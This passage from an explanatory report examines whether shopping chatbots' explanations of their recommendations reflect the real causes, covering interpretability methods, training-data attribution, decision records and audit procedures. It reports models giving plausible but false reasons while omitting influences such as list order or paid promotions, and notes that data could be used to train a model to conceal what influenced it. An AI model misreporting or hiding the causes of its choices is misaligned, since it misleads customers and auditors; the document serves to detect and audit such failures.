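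For notes in the system prompt, the same model missed 80% of the influential ones and wrongly credited about 4% of the others:

(0.2 × 0.80) / (0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.96) ≈ 0.17

When the model denies that something influenced its recommendation, the chance that it did falls from 20% to 2% for a user's suggestion, but only to 17% for an instruction from the operator. A customer who reads "nothing else influenced this recommendation" can't tell which figure applies.

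These models were fairly small and answered quiz questions, where matching answers are easy to check. Zhou and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same data to train a model to conceal what influenced it. A shop that takes money for promotions would have a motive to train its chatbot to conceal them, or at least no strong motive to train it to report them.

### Three views of the headphones sentence

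Researchers draw different conclusions from this evidence. Some consider self-reports unreliable, and the descriptions of procedures that never ran are probably the best support for this view. Others consider the reports useful though imperfect. Hong and Roth's results fit this position, and Herrewijnen and colleagues partly share it, since they suggest that people evaluate a self-explanation as an argument, not as an account of how the model reached its answer. Still others think models can learn to report on themselves accurately.

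The views lead to different predictions about the chatbot's explanation, "because you liked similar products and customers give it 4.5 stars". Suppose the language model recommends whichever pair is first on the shortlist, and an engineer swaps A and B on that list.

If self-reports are unreliable, the chatbot will now recommend B "because you liked similar products and customers give it 4.6 stars". It will give the same kind of reason for the opposite choice and never mention the order. Given the results with planted cues, this is the most likely outcome for a current model without special training.

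If self-reports are useful though imperfect, the chatbot's explanation should help the customer predict what the shop will recommend next time, and in most cases it will. It should also help her decide whether she wants A, since the rating and the similarity it cites are real, but it won't help her find out that B suits her better.

If accurate self-reporting is a skill, a chatbot trained on many swapped shortlists should learn to write, "I recommended A because it was first on the list I received." The results for tool outputs make this plausible, though nobody has tried it with product shortlists. Unless the ranker's output included the 0.2 bonus, the chatbot could still only say that it doesn't know why A was first.

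## Reasons inside the model and in its training data

A language model's account of its own choice may be wrong, but the choice still has causes, and an engineer can look for them without asking the model. If the model picks headphones A from the shop's shortlist, "the model's real reason" could mean any of three things.

| Kind of reason | Question | Possible answer | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|---|
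| Inputs | Which parts of the prompt changed the choice? | The instruction "mention our own brand first" | Delete the instruction and rerun |
| Internal computation | How did the model get from the prompt to the product? | The instruction changed an internal state, which made A's name more likely | Change the state, or split it into readable parts |
| Training examples | Why does the model respond to the prompt in this way? | Sales staff recommended A in most of the chats used for fine-tuning | Estimate the effect of leaving those chats out |

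All three answers can be true of one recommendation. Deletion tests and Shapley values deal only with the inputs.

### Copying an internal state between runs

A language model turns each word of the prompt into a list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. The last layer's numbers determine how likely each possible next word is. Researchers call the numbers along the way activations. Activation patching copies some of them from one run into another to find out which ones matter. *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (2025) uses this method to study how models judge whether a document answers a query. Adapted to the headphones, it has four steps:

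1. Run the prompt with the line "promoted: yes" next to A, and record how strongly the model favours A.
2. Run it with "promoted: no" and save the activations.
3. Repeat the first run, but replace the activations at one layer and one word with the saved ones.
4. Check whether the choice moves from A towards B.

Let A's lead be the probability of A minus the probability of B. Suppose the lead is 0.60 with the promotion and −0.20 without it, and that one patch lowers it from 0.60 to 0. The patched activations then carry

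(0.60 − 0) / (0.60 + 0.20) = 75%

of the promotion's effect. The percentages for different patches needn't add up to 100, because the same information passes through several layers on its way to the answer.

*CURE* (Chen, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) applied patching to recommenders built on GPT-2 and Llama 2. These models take a person's history of films or books and answer yes or no to whether the person would like another one. For the second run, the researchers replaced one item in the history with a less related one. They tried up to 30 swaps and kept the one that most reduced the model's preference for "yes". They then estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the change. In one example, the parts they identified responded mainly to *GoldenEye* and *Congo*, which share a genre with the film the model was asked about.

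They aimed to remove past users' data from a trained model, not to explain recommendations. Updating only the parts they had found took about 3 hours for Llama 2 on film data, compared with 37 hours for full retraining. The updated model was closer to the retrained one than the models rival methods produced, which is indirect evidence that these parts matter.

Patching results can also vary with the researcher's choice of prompt pair, component size and success measure, as *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns. A shop that patches only one pair of prompts could easily attribute a recommendation to the wrong component. Even if the result is correct, a customer can't use a finding such as "the promotion acts through layer 12".

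### Splitting a state into readable features

A sparse autoencoder tries to make activations readable. It is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at a time:

h = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = W′h + b′

Here h holds the strength of each feature, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts W, W′, b and b′ to minimise

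‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives a shorter description that leaves more out.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on a small film recommender that had learned only from the order in which people watched films. Some of the autoencoders' features matched genres, although the recommender had no genre data. The best feature for horror had a correlation of 0.71 with the genre, and the best for crime had 0.29. The best correlation averaged 0.44 over all genres, compared with 0.20 for the recommender's original activations. Other features responded to *Star Wars* films, Japanese anime or films from around 2004 and 2005. When the researchers set the science-fiction feature to a very high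 value for one user, all the recommended films were science fiction.

They also measured how much of the recommender's behaviour the features preserve. They replaced one layer's output with its reconstruction from the features, then scored how high the recommender ranked the next film each person watched.

| Average number of active features | Accuracy score |
|---|---|
| Original layer | 0.100 |
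| 102 | 0.098 |
| 29 | 0.095 |
| 9.3 | 0.087 |
| 2.7 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.039 |

With almost no active features, the recommender still scored 0.039, probably by suggesting popular films to everyone. So the layer's information about the individual viewer adds about 0.061 to the score. The recommender kept 0.019 of that, or roughly 31%, with 2.7 active features, and 79% with 9.3. If this recommender is typical, a chat reply that names two or three features will leave out most of what made the recommendation personal, even if it describes those features perfectly.

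Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026) at Amazon applied the method to shoppers in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*. They invented 100,000 customers, each a mixture of a few of 75 types, such as 70% "dog lover" and 30% "new parent". A language model wrote their purchase histories, and a recommender trained on these histories summarised each customer as a list of 256 numbers. The autoencoder recovered 73 of the 75 types from these lists. It was worse at recovering how much of each type a customer was, scoring 0.58 where the best possible linear method would score 0.78. An explanation such as "mainly because you have a dog" requires the amounts as well as the types.

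Nobody knows real customers' types in advance, so Kozaczuk and colleagues had a language model compare the histories of people for whom a feature was active with those of people for whom it wasn't, then propose a name for the feature. In their example of people who watch the *Jurassic Park* films, one of the five most descriptive features was "Low-quality 1990s action blockbuster". A shop would probably not say that to a customer, but a politer phrase such as "exciting classics" would describe a different set of films.

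Readable features can also expose more than the customer wants to share. In data on real purchases, the people the method ranked most likely to be new parents or to have moved house were about five times as likely as average to have reported that event. A chatbot that explains its recommendations faithfully might have to tell a customer that it suggested a product because they seem to have had a baby.

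### Readable features with little effect

A feature's label describes what the feature responds to, not how it affects the recommendations. In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) found 50 features in a recommender trained on Amazon fashion data, and a language model linked six of them to women's clothing. The researchers then changed the strength of those six features for 50 users. Women's products made up 53% of the recommendations before the change, 54% when the researchers increased the features' strength by half and 52% when they reduced it by half, a shift each way of half a product in a list of 50.

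One of the six features also activated on products that the recommender did not treat as similar. The language model that labelled the features grouped these products under women's clothing because they shared a catalogue category. A shop that used this feature to tell a customer "you like women's clothing" would be repeating the language model's interpretation.

Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, found a more extreme mismatch. They studied a recommender that reads a short written profile of a person and predicts how that person will rate a film. They used a simple classifier to estimate from the recommender's activations whether the profile belonged to a fan of romance or of crime. Adding a "crime" direction to the activations raised the classifier's estimate for crime from 6% to 100%, but it changed the average rank of crime films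 among 330 candidates by at most 0.2 places.

The researchers had partly guaranteed the change in the classifier's estimate, because they built the added direction from the same difference between crime and romance that the classifier detects. Surprisingly, adding it had no effect on the ranking. The recommender had learned to predict ratings mostly from how generously a person rated films and how good a film was, so changing the profile raised or lowered the predictions for all genres alike. In a separate test, the researchers ranked one film each person had liked among 99 that the person hadn't interacted with. When the recommender also received film descriptions, it did no better than chance, and a list of the most popular films did better.

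The explanation "Because you like crime thrillers" would have matched both the profile and the activations but still been false. Another popular method, highlighting the words the model is most sensitive to, did not help either, because 11 of the top 20 words were the same for a network with random, untrained parameters.

### Tracing a language model's steps

A single state can't show how one step leads to the next. *Circuit Tracing*, from the AI company Anthropic, introduces a method for this that builds a replacement model, in which readable features stand in for part of each layer, and then draws an attribution graph for one prompt. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) describes the graph as linking the words of the prompt, the active features and the candidate next words. The strength of a link is the activity of its source multiplied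 by the weight of the connection. If a feature for "first in the list" had an activity of 4 and a connection of weight 0.3 to A's name, it would add 1.2 to that name's score.

An engineer could compare such a graph with the reason the chatbot gives. If the strongest path to A's name starts at its place in the list, and the customer's history contributes little, the explanation "you liked similar products" is suspect.

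The graph covers only part of the computation, though. It takes the model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, as given. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the replacement matches the original exactly on a given prompt only because "error nodes" account for whatever the features miss. If a promotion has its effect through an error node, the graph shows that something happened there but doesn't show what it was.

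How much the features miss varies widely. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that when features fully replaced the model's activations, the most likely next word stayed the same on only about 50% of a varied set of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a replacement of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on prompts about one kind of task. The two tests used different models and texts, so a shop would have to measure agreement on its own chatbot's conversations. People also simplify a graph before they interpret it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* mentions a study in which the interpreted circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21, where 1 would mean the circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour.

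### What past customers contributed

To learn why a model responds to a prompt as it does, one has to look at its training. Influence functions, which ACCENT uses to estimate the effect of a customer's own purchases, can also be applied to other people's data. They estimate how an answer would change if one training example had been absent, without retraining the model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the formula as

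influence of example z on answer a = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error, which is low when the model gives a text a high probability. ∇L(z) describes how a small change to each of the model's internal numbers would affect its error on the training example z, and ∇L(a) does the same for the answer a. H, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the training error, and so how far the internal numbers would shift without z. A positive result means the answer would be less likely without z.

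The simplest possible sales model shows how this works. Suppose it has a single internal number, the share of past chats in which staff recommended A, and it recommends A if that share is above one half. It learned from 1,000 chats, of which 700 recommended A and 300 recommended B, so the number is 0.70. For one chat that recommended A, the formula predicts that removal would change it by

(0.70 − 1) / 1,000 = −0.0003

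The exact new value is 699 / 999, which is almost the same. But estimates for single examples can badly understate the effect of a group. Suppose the shop removes the 600 chats by staff who earned a commission on A. Adding up 600 separate estimates gives 0.70 − 0.18 = 0.52, which predicts that the model would still recommend A. In fact, 100 of the remaining 400 chats recommend A, so the true value is 0.25 and the model would recommend B.

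Real language models are also too large for H to be calculated exactly, so every practical method approximates it. Sindlinger and colleagues tested three approximations on small models of the GPT-2 type. They trained each model with and without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical pattern or fact, and kept the cases in which only the model trained with those sentences had learned it. Then they measured what share of the ten most influential training sentences came from the removed set. The share was up to 86% for sentences such as "there are few cars", but at most 35% for facts, such as which city is a country's capital. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences for a fact mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects.

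An engineer who looked up the chats that most influenced a recommendation of A might therefore find many that only mention A or headphones. A keyword search is worth trying first. For sentences with words such as "himself", an ordinary search found the right examples every time, while the best influence method found them 30% of the time.

A shop's fine-tuning data may be easier to trace, because there is much less of it. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports results for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on 2,048 short stories. A method called MAGIC, which follows the effect of each example through every training step, predicted what would happen if a random 1% or 5% of the stories were left out. Its predictions scored more than 0.99 out of 1 against real retraining. Removing the 600 commission chats would be a much harder test, because they make up 60% of the shop's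 data and all push the model in the same direction. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) adds that over thousands of steps of a model's original training, the calculation produces numbers too large for the computer to handle, and that corrected scores still need checking against retraining.

Other researchers are more sceptical of influence estimates for fine-tuned models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed the data or changed its weight. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) also warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever attribution method supports the claim they want to make. For example, a shop that wanted to play down the influence of its commission chats could add up their separate estimates.

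### A chatbot that learned from its sales staff

Now suppose the shop has fine-tuned a real language model on those 1,000 chats. The prompt mentions no promotion, and the ranker adds no bonus. A customer asks for headphones for the train, and the chatbot recommends A "because you liked similar products".

An engineer deletes the customer's history and reruns the request 100 times. The chatbot recommends A 85 times, as often as before. Given the same request, the version from before fine-tuning recommends A 50 times, and a version fine-tuned without the commission chats recommends it 48 times. The preference for A came from those chats, not from the customer's history.

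The chatbot's recommendation came from conversations that other people had before this customer arrived, so a faithful explanation would be "our sales staff often recommended this pair, and I learned from their chats". Rewordings such as "partly because you liked similar products" or "this pair matches your taste, which is why I chose it" would still be false, because they give the customer's preferences as the cause.

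No single chat is the reason either. In the model with one internal number, the recommendation would change only if the shop removed at least 400 of the 700 chats that recommended A, and any 400 would do. The explanation therefore has to describe the group. Showing the customer one chat would not help, and it could violate the privacy of the person who wrote to the shop.

The explanation should also say why the staff favoured A, and the chats may not contain that information. "Our staff often recommended this pair" is a good reason to buy if they recommended A because customers rarely returned it, but it leaves out what matters most to her if they did so for the commission. The transcripts and the model's internal numbers could be identical in both cases, so the shop would have to check its payroll to tell which one applies.

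Her history could still affect the recommendation in a different version of the case. If the staff pushed A only to customers who already owned a speaker by the same maker, the model might learn to do the same. Deleting the speaker from her history would then change the recommendation, and "because you own the speaker" would be true. But she would take it to mean that the two products go well together, when the model had learned the connection from a sales tactic.

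A language model's original training can also create such preferences. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) tested six models and found that the best predictor of how prominently they recommended a brand was how often people searched for it on Google. This is a correlation and doesn't identify the texts responsible, but a customer's purchase history wouldn't show her how often people search for a brand.

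### Whether testing from outside is enough

The shop's owner could object that explaining a headphone recommendation doesn't require looking inside the model. A customer wants to know whether the stated reason made a difference, and the shop can test that by deleting the reason and checking whether the recommendation changes. Chu and Hou measured the effects of price, ratings, list position and brand without access to the models' internals. They also found that brand made no difference when a product was clearly good or clearly bad. Findings from inside a model also need to be confirmed by testing its behavior, as the crime films example shows. A shop that rents its language model from another company usually can't see the model's activations or other internal numbers.

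This is mostly right. A deletion test is an easier and more reliable way to refute the explanation "because you liked similar products" than any feature label. The engineer in the sales-chat case used only tests from outside the model.

An outside test covers only the causes someone thinks to vary. Klenitskiy and colleagues inspected a film recommender and came across a feature that responds to films from 2004 and 2005, which few people would have thought to test for. Readable features can suggest what to test, though they can't replace the test.

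Outside tests are also weaker at finding where a preference came from. Swapping the brand names of A and B would reveal that the chatbot favours A's maker, but the result would look the same whether the cause was a commission, a low rate of returns or the brand's fame online. The customer would draw a different conclusion from each. A shop that did its own fine-tuning can train another version without the chats it suspects of causing the preference and compare the two. If the preference was already in the rented model, the shop has neither the training texts nor the means to retrain it, and its chatbot can truthfully say only that it tends to favour this brand and that the shop doesn't know why.

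## Building a chatbot whose explanations can be checked

A shop that rents a language model may never find out why the model favours a brand, but it can decide how much of the product choice to leave to the model. In one design, the model picks the product and then explains its pick. In the other, a ranker simple enough to inspect picks the product and records its reasons, and the model only puts those reasons into words.

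Letting the language model choose the product is the most flexible design, because the model can handle almost any request, including "headphones that don't look silly with a suit". *Towards Trustworthy LLM-Based Recommendation via Rationale Integration* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a single model that produces both the recommendation and a step-by-step reason for it, and notes that most existing systems still add the reason afterwards. *MATRAG* (Mehta, 2026) splits the work among several GPT-4 agents. One scores the candidates and writes out its reasoning, and another turns that reasoning into an explanation. In both systems, the written reasoning may leave out what determined the choice, and an engineer can find out whether it has only by rerunning the system many times.

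If the ranker is inspectable, an engineer can read the reasons for a recommendation from its calculation. A language model can still introduce errors when it interprets the customer's request or words the reply.

### Two laptop advisers

In *What Did I Say Again?*, Schott, Hienert and Papenmeier (2024) tested an early version of the inspectable design. Their chatbot asked about price, screen size, storage and other features, and filtered 3,638 laptops after each answer. Small neural networks turned vague answers such as "rather small" into ranges such as 12 to 14 inches. The chatbot then showed one laptop to each of 135 people in the United Kingdom. One group saw no explanation, another saw the relevant features highlighted, and a third saw both the highlighting and notes such as "You said: [...] So I searched for: 15 inches or less".

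| Rated from 1 to 5 | No explanation | Highlighting | Highlighting and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adviser explained why it recommended this laptop | 3.04 | 3.26 | 3.96 |
| The adviser told me how it considered my preferences | 3.30 | 3.42 | 4.13 |
| I understood why it recommended this laptop | 4.00 | 4.09 | 4.29 |
| Confidence in my decision | 3.79 | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| Likelihood of buying | 3.19 | 3.23 | 3.36 |

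Only the differences in the first two rows were too large to attribute to chance. People noticed that the notes explained something, but the study doesn't show that the notes improved their understanding or their decisions. With about 45 people in each group, the study could have missed a small effect.

The notes let a customer catch a misunderstanding. About 30% of participants said they were unlikely to buy the laptop, and roughly a quarter of those complained that the chatbot had misread their preferences. But the notes didn't mention that when several laptops passed the filters, the chatbot picked the one with the highest customer rating. In those cases, "You said you wanted a small screen" explains why the laptop was eligible, but not why the chatbot chose it over the other eligible ones.

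*Cleo* (Schott, Hienert and Lattenkamp, 2026) describes a successor that uses the same number of laptops but ranks them by formula. A language model first turns the customer's words into requirements, so "casual gaming" becomes a dedicated graphics processor and 32 GB of memory. Software corrects invalid values. The ranker removes laptops of the wrong brand or graphics type. It then gives each remaining laptop penalties, called losses, for differing from the desired price, memory, storage and screen size. The laptop with the smallest total loss comes first. A button labelled "Why this ranking?" opens a table of these losses, which come from the same calculation as the ranking.

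Cleo's printed example shows how a chatbot can make errors even when its ranker is sound. A customer wants an MSI laptop with 1,000 GB of storage for at most £1,000. One candidate costs £1,291 and has enough storage, while another costs £887 but has only 512 GB. In what appears to be the loss table for these two laptops, the more expensive one has a total loss of 0.58 and the cheaper one 0.97, so the ranker places the more expensive one higher. But the language model's comparison describes the cheaper one as "the best fit for your budget and needs". The designers had asked the model to add a short recommendation of its own to each comparison, which returned part of the choice from the ranker to the model.

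The table's legend also seems to be wrong. According to the legend, a price loss of 0.25 means 25% over budget. A price of £1,291 is 29% over budget, but the table shows 0.58, which is twice that. The storage loss is also about twice the shortfall, so the ranker may double both figures, a step missing from the legend. A customer or auditor can find such a mistake because the table shows the numbers. Schott and colleagues had not yet tested Cleo on users, but they proposed three studies.

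### The right data and a vague sentence

Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues (2025), in *From latent factors to language*, started from a film recommender with numbers that people can interpret. It treats each viewer as a mixture of five types and predicts how each type would rate every film. The viewer's predicted rating is the average of the types' ratings, weighted by the viewer's mixture. If a viewer is 70% one type and 30% another, and those types would give a film 4.5 and 3.0, the prediction is

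0.7 × 4.5 + 0.3 × 3.0 = 4.05

A language model described the viewer types from their ratings, giving them names such as "The Thrill Seeker", and then wrote the explanations. At a Belgian university, 326 students and staff each judged three recommendations. One group got no explanations. The other groups got explanations based on the viewer types, films they had liked, or both.

People rated explanations based on liked films as slightly more transparent than those based on viewer types. Manderlier and colleagues consider this counterintuitive because the recommender uses the types and doesn't use the liked films directly. Their reasoning slightly overstates the difference, since the recommender learned each viewer's mixture of types from that viewer's ratings.

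The prompts also explain much of the result. For the type-based explanations, Manderlier and colleagues told the language model not to mention how the types were weighted. One explanation praises *Jurassic Park* for its "mix of epic action and deeper reflections on human ambition", which reveals nothing about how the recommender works. Several participants complained that such texts could apply to any film or any user. The study therefore compared vague sentences with concrete ones and doesn't show that people prefer unfaithful explanations to faithful ones.

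In the last step, the software drew three films at random from up to 20 with a predicted rating of at least 4, to vary the recommendations. No group learned about this step. A faithful explanation would have been "this is one of about 20 films we think you'd like, and we picked it at random".

### Limiting what the language model can cite

A shop can restrict the language model's explanations to the ranker's reasons and check that they cite nothing else. Leng, Liu and Ruiz (2026), in *Interpretable Recommendations and Parameter-Grounded Explanations with Multi-Graph Attention*, do this for restaurants. Their recommender records which similar restaurants and which features contributed most to each prediction. The language model receives only these restaurants and features, and must list the ones it uses on a separate line. Software rejects drafts that cite anything else and removes the list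 before the customer sees the text.

The system then chooses among the drafts that pass. It scores them on six aims, including persuasiveness, which Leng and colleagues weighted by how well each predicted engagement in a pilot study. Even if every draft is accurate, the system will tend to select the one that sells best. If a shop used this method for headphones A, a draft that mentions the promotion would pass the check but probably score lower than one that doesn't. To prevent this, the shop would have to reject every draft that omits a decisive input.

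Leng and colleagues also offer a mode that fills in fixed templates without a language model. In an automatic quality check, hand-written templates scored 2.83 for fluency, while the language model's text scored 4.00. A shop might accept clumsier sentences so that it knows exactly what its chatbot can say.

### What an inspectable ranker costs

Leng and colleagues compared two versions of their recommender to measure how much accuracy is lost by making its reasons readable. The readable version had a typical error of 1.21 stars in Ontario and 1.25 in Pennsylvania, compared with 1.13 and 1.22 for the more complex version. The readable version still did about as well as the best rival method.

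The loss can be larger when measured in money. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) cites a field experiment in which restricting a firm to interpretable policies cut its profits by 7.5%, or 23 cents per customer. The paper argues that this trade-off is avoidable. In its system, RecPIE, a language model writes one reason why a person would like a place and one reason why they wouldn't. A neural network uses both reasons and the person's history to predict a rating. Training rewards the language model for reasons that improve the predictions. On Google Maps data, RecPIE's typical error was 3.3% lower than the best competing method's.

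RecPIE shows that written reasons can make a recommender more accurate, but the neural network that makes the prediction is still opaque and can use the person's history directly, bypassing the reasons. Hou and colleagues prevent this by hiding the rest of the history from the model when it makes its choice.

An inspectable ranker is also less flexible than a language model. Schott and colleagues name Cleo's fixed weights as a limitation. In the 2024 study, 37% of those unlikely to buy wanted a different brand or operating system, which the chatbot had never asked about. A language model could have taken a remark about either into account. A shop can recover some of this flexibility by letting the language model turn remarks into requirements, as Cleo does, and showing the customer the result. For example, "for the train" might become "noise cancelling: yes", which the customer can correct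 and the ranker can use. When no product attribute captures a request, such as for headphones that look good with a suit, the language model has to choose, and the chatbot should say that it can't reliably explain the choice.

### A decision record for the headphones

Whichever design a shop uses, it needs a decision record, a stored log of what went into one recommendation. For headphones A, it could look like this:

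| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Customer's request | Wireless headphones for the train |
| History items used | Portable speaker, bought last spring; in-ear headphones, returned in March |
| Similarity to history | A 0.60, B 0.80 |
| Star rating when the ranker ran | A 4.5, B 4.6 |
| Promotion flag | A yes, B no |
| Scores | A 0.770, B 0.676 |
| Scores without the promotion | A 0.570, B 0.676 |
| Shortlist sent to the language model | A, B, in that order |
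| Ranker version | Weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 |
| System prompt | Full text at the time |
| Language model | Exact version and settings |
| Reply | Full text that the customer saw |

The software has to write these entries as it makes the recommendation, because a record that the language model fills in afterwards is only another self-explanation.

This record supports the following explanation: "A came first because its maker pays us to promote it. Without that payment, I would have recommended B, which is closer to what you've bought before and has a slightly higher rating." An engineer can check every part against a field in the table. The record doesn't support "because you liked similar products", since B is more similar to the customer's past purchases.

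If a customer's similarity is 0.90 to A and 0.50 to B, A scores 0.920 and B scores 0.526. Without the promotion, A would score 0.720 and still rank first. The chatbot could then say, "A is closer to what you've bought before. Its maker also pays us to promote it, but it would have come first anyway." An auditor can confirm from the record that A would have come first without the promotion.

If the language model makes the final choice, the same fields record everything it received but not why it chose A. An engineer can then use them mainly to repeat the request with one input changed. This works only while the shop can run the same model, and companies that rent out models regularly retire old versions, so a shop that rents its model should audit recent conversations.

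### An audit, step by step

An auditor with access to these records can estimate how often the chatbot's explanations are unfaithful:

1. Draw a random sample of conversations in which the chatbot recommended a product and gave a reason.
2. List every reason in the text that the customer saw. "You liked similar products and customers give it 4.5 stars" contains two.
3. Change the input behind one of these reasons and leave everything else alone, for example by deleting the history or giving all products the same rating.
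4. Rerun the original and the changed version with the same language model and system prompt. If the language model has any part in the choice, do this about 100 times each.
5. Compare how often each version recommends the product.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with inputs that the reply didn't mention, such as the promotion flag, the order of the shortlist, the brand names, instructions in the system prompt and guesses about the customer's income.

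A conversation fails if a stated reason made no difference, or if the reply left out an influence that changed the recommendation and would have changed the customer's conclusion. Before concluding that a stated reason made no difference, the auditor should also remove any close substitute for it, such as a second purchase of nearly the same product. The auditor should decide in advance how large a difference must be to count, because it is tempting to adjust the threshold after seeing the results.

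As the earlier removal tests showed, the original explanation of headphones A fails in both ways.

The audit also needs a control for the effect of changing the prompt at all. Hou and colleagues include a version that changes how the stated preferences are presented but keeps their meaning. If that change shifts the recommendation as much as deleting a purchase does, the deletion gives no evidence that the purchase itself influenced the recommendation.

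The number of conversations depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a margin of error e at 95% confidence, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / e²

where p is the true failure rate. This rate is unknown, so the auditor uses 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of 5 percentage points, the result is

1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 384.2

so 385 conversations are enough, whether the shop has had ten thousand or ten million. If 77 of them fail, the estimate is 20%, with a margin of about 4 points.

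The formula holds only if the sample is random and the verdicts are correct. If the auditor judged each conversation from only a few reruns, some faithful explanations would fail by chance, and sampling more conversations would not fix this. The margin also applies only to the average across all recommendations. If one recommendation in ten involves a promoted product, the sample contains about 39 of them, and the margin for those is about 16 points. The shop has the most reason to mislead customers about promoted products, so the auditor should draw a separate sample of 385 for them.

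### Tests with a reason known in advance

A chatbot's explanations are easier to test when the auditor already knows the real reason for a recommendation and doesn't have to discover it. Wang and colleagues tried this with RecPIE, using four cases from Google Maps where the reason seemed obvious. In one, a person who had been to Joy Sushi and Yugen Ramen got a recommendation for a Japanese tapas restaurant. A method passed if its explanation named at least one of the relevant places. RecPIE and all four rival methods passed in every case.

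Wang and colleagues call this a basic sanity check, and it can't serve as more than that. They chose the "real" reasons by common sense, but the recommender might have picked the tapas restaurant because it is popular. A language model that only writes plausible justifications would also mention the sushi.

A shop that controls its ranker can set the reason itself. In a test copy of the headphones shop, an engineer could use four different rankers:

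| What decides the order | First | Faithful reason |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings only | B | It has the higher rating |
| Similarity to history only | B | It is closer to past purchases |
| Promotion only | A | Its maker pays the shop |
| A random draw | A or B | The system picked it at random |

The first two rankers recommend the same product for different reasons, so a chatbot that gives the same single reason both times is wrong at least once. When the product is drawn at random, any reason based on the customer's tastes is false, even if it describes those tastes accurately. A chatbot that passes these tests may still give wrong explanations when several inputs act together, so the audit is still needed.

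Wang and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't rely on common sense. They compared how much the predicted rating changed when they removed a place the explanation mentioned from the person's history and when they removed an unmentioned one instead. Removing a mentioned place changed RecPIE's prediction 1.71 times as much as removing an unmentioned one. For the older model PETER, the ratio was only 1.04, so the places its explanations named had little more effect than the others. Even for RecPIE, an unmentioned place had on average more than half the effect of a mentioned one. The true ratio may be higher, though, because the researchers didn't change the explanation, so RecPIE's neural network still received the removed place's name through it.

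### Why reading the explanation is not enough

Having people or language models rate explanations takes less effort than reruns. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (Wardatzky, Rossetto and colleagues, 2026) shows what such ratings miss. The study used a recommender that finds a path from a film someone has watched to a new film through a shared feature, such as a genre or a director. The path records how the system reached the recommendation.

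A language model explained 989 recommendations, using 18 prompts for each. Some prompts contained the path. When a prompt contained neither the path nor the person's history, the model made up viewing habits for the person. Fourteen language models rated all the explanations on a five-point scale, and 216 people rated a selection.

| What the explaining model received | People's rating | Language models' rating |
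|---|---|---|
| The real path | 3.12 | 2.61 |
| The person's history, no path | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| Neither, but an instruction to aim for transparency and write for a layperson | 3.63 | 3.55 |

People gave their highest average rating to explanations that could not have been based on facts about the person or the system. The language models also rated these explanations almost a full point above those based on the real path.

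Length explains part of this, because the path-based explanations were usually a single sentence, and both people and models rated longer texts higher. The raters were also judging recommendations meant for someone else. A customer might notice a made-up claim about her own viewing habits, but she couldn't tell whether a true fact about her had affected the ranking. Telling the model to aim for transparency also raised the transparency ratings, so a shop could improve its score by editing the prompt without revealing anything more about its system.

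Comparing the explanation with the model's written reasoning is only slightly better. MATRAG's faithfulness score is the share of claims in the explanation that follow from the retrieved facts or the reasoning agent's text. If that agent favours a product because of its brand but writes about its sound quality, an explanation that repeats the claim about sound quality gets a perfect score.

### Auditing from outside

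Researchers and consumer groups usually have no access to a company's records. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) studied what outsiders can find out without them. The team sent 117 real shopping questions to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above some search results. They asked each question three times and also sent it to ChatGPT's and Gemini's APIs, the connections that software developers use, collecting 1,536 responses in total.

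On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared only 18% of their recommended products, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. The real overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products. ChatGPT still used phrases of personal preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product. An auditor who asked only once would get a confident recommendation that might not come up again.

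The APIs are cheaper to test, but their results may not apply to what customers see. When asked the same question moments apart, ChatGPT's website and its API shared only 12% of the websites they cited. The citations also don't show why the chatbot made a recommendation. ChatGPT's API retrieved about 37 web pages per answer and cited about three, and nobody outside the company can tell which of the 37 affected the choice.

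An outside auditor can still test reasons that come from the customer's message by sending the message many times, with and without the remark about the train, but can't switch off a promotion bonus in the ranker. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used the chatbots without logging in, so their results don't cover recommendations based on a customer's history.

Regulators can have some of these systems inspected more closely. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which subjects it to independent audits and gives researchers rights to access data. An ordinary shop's chatbot is far too small for that category.

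### Privacy, trade secrets, cost and incentives

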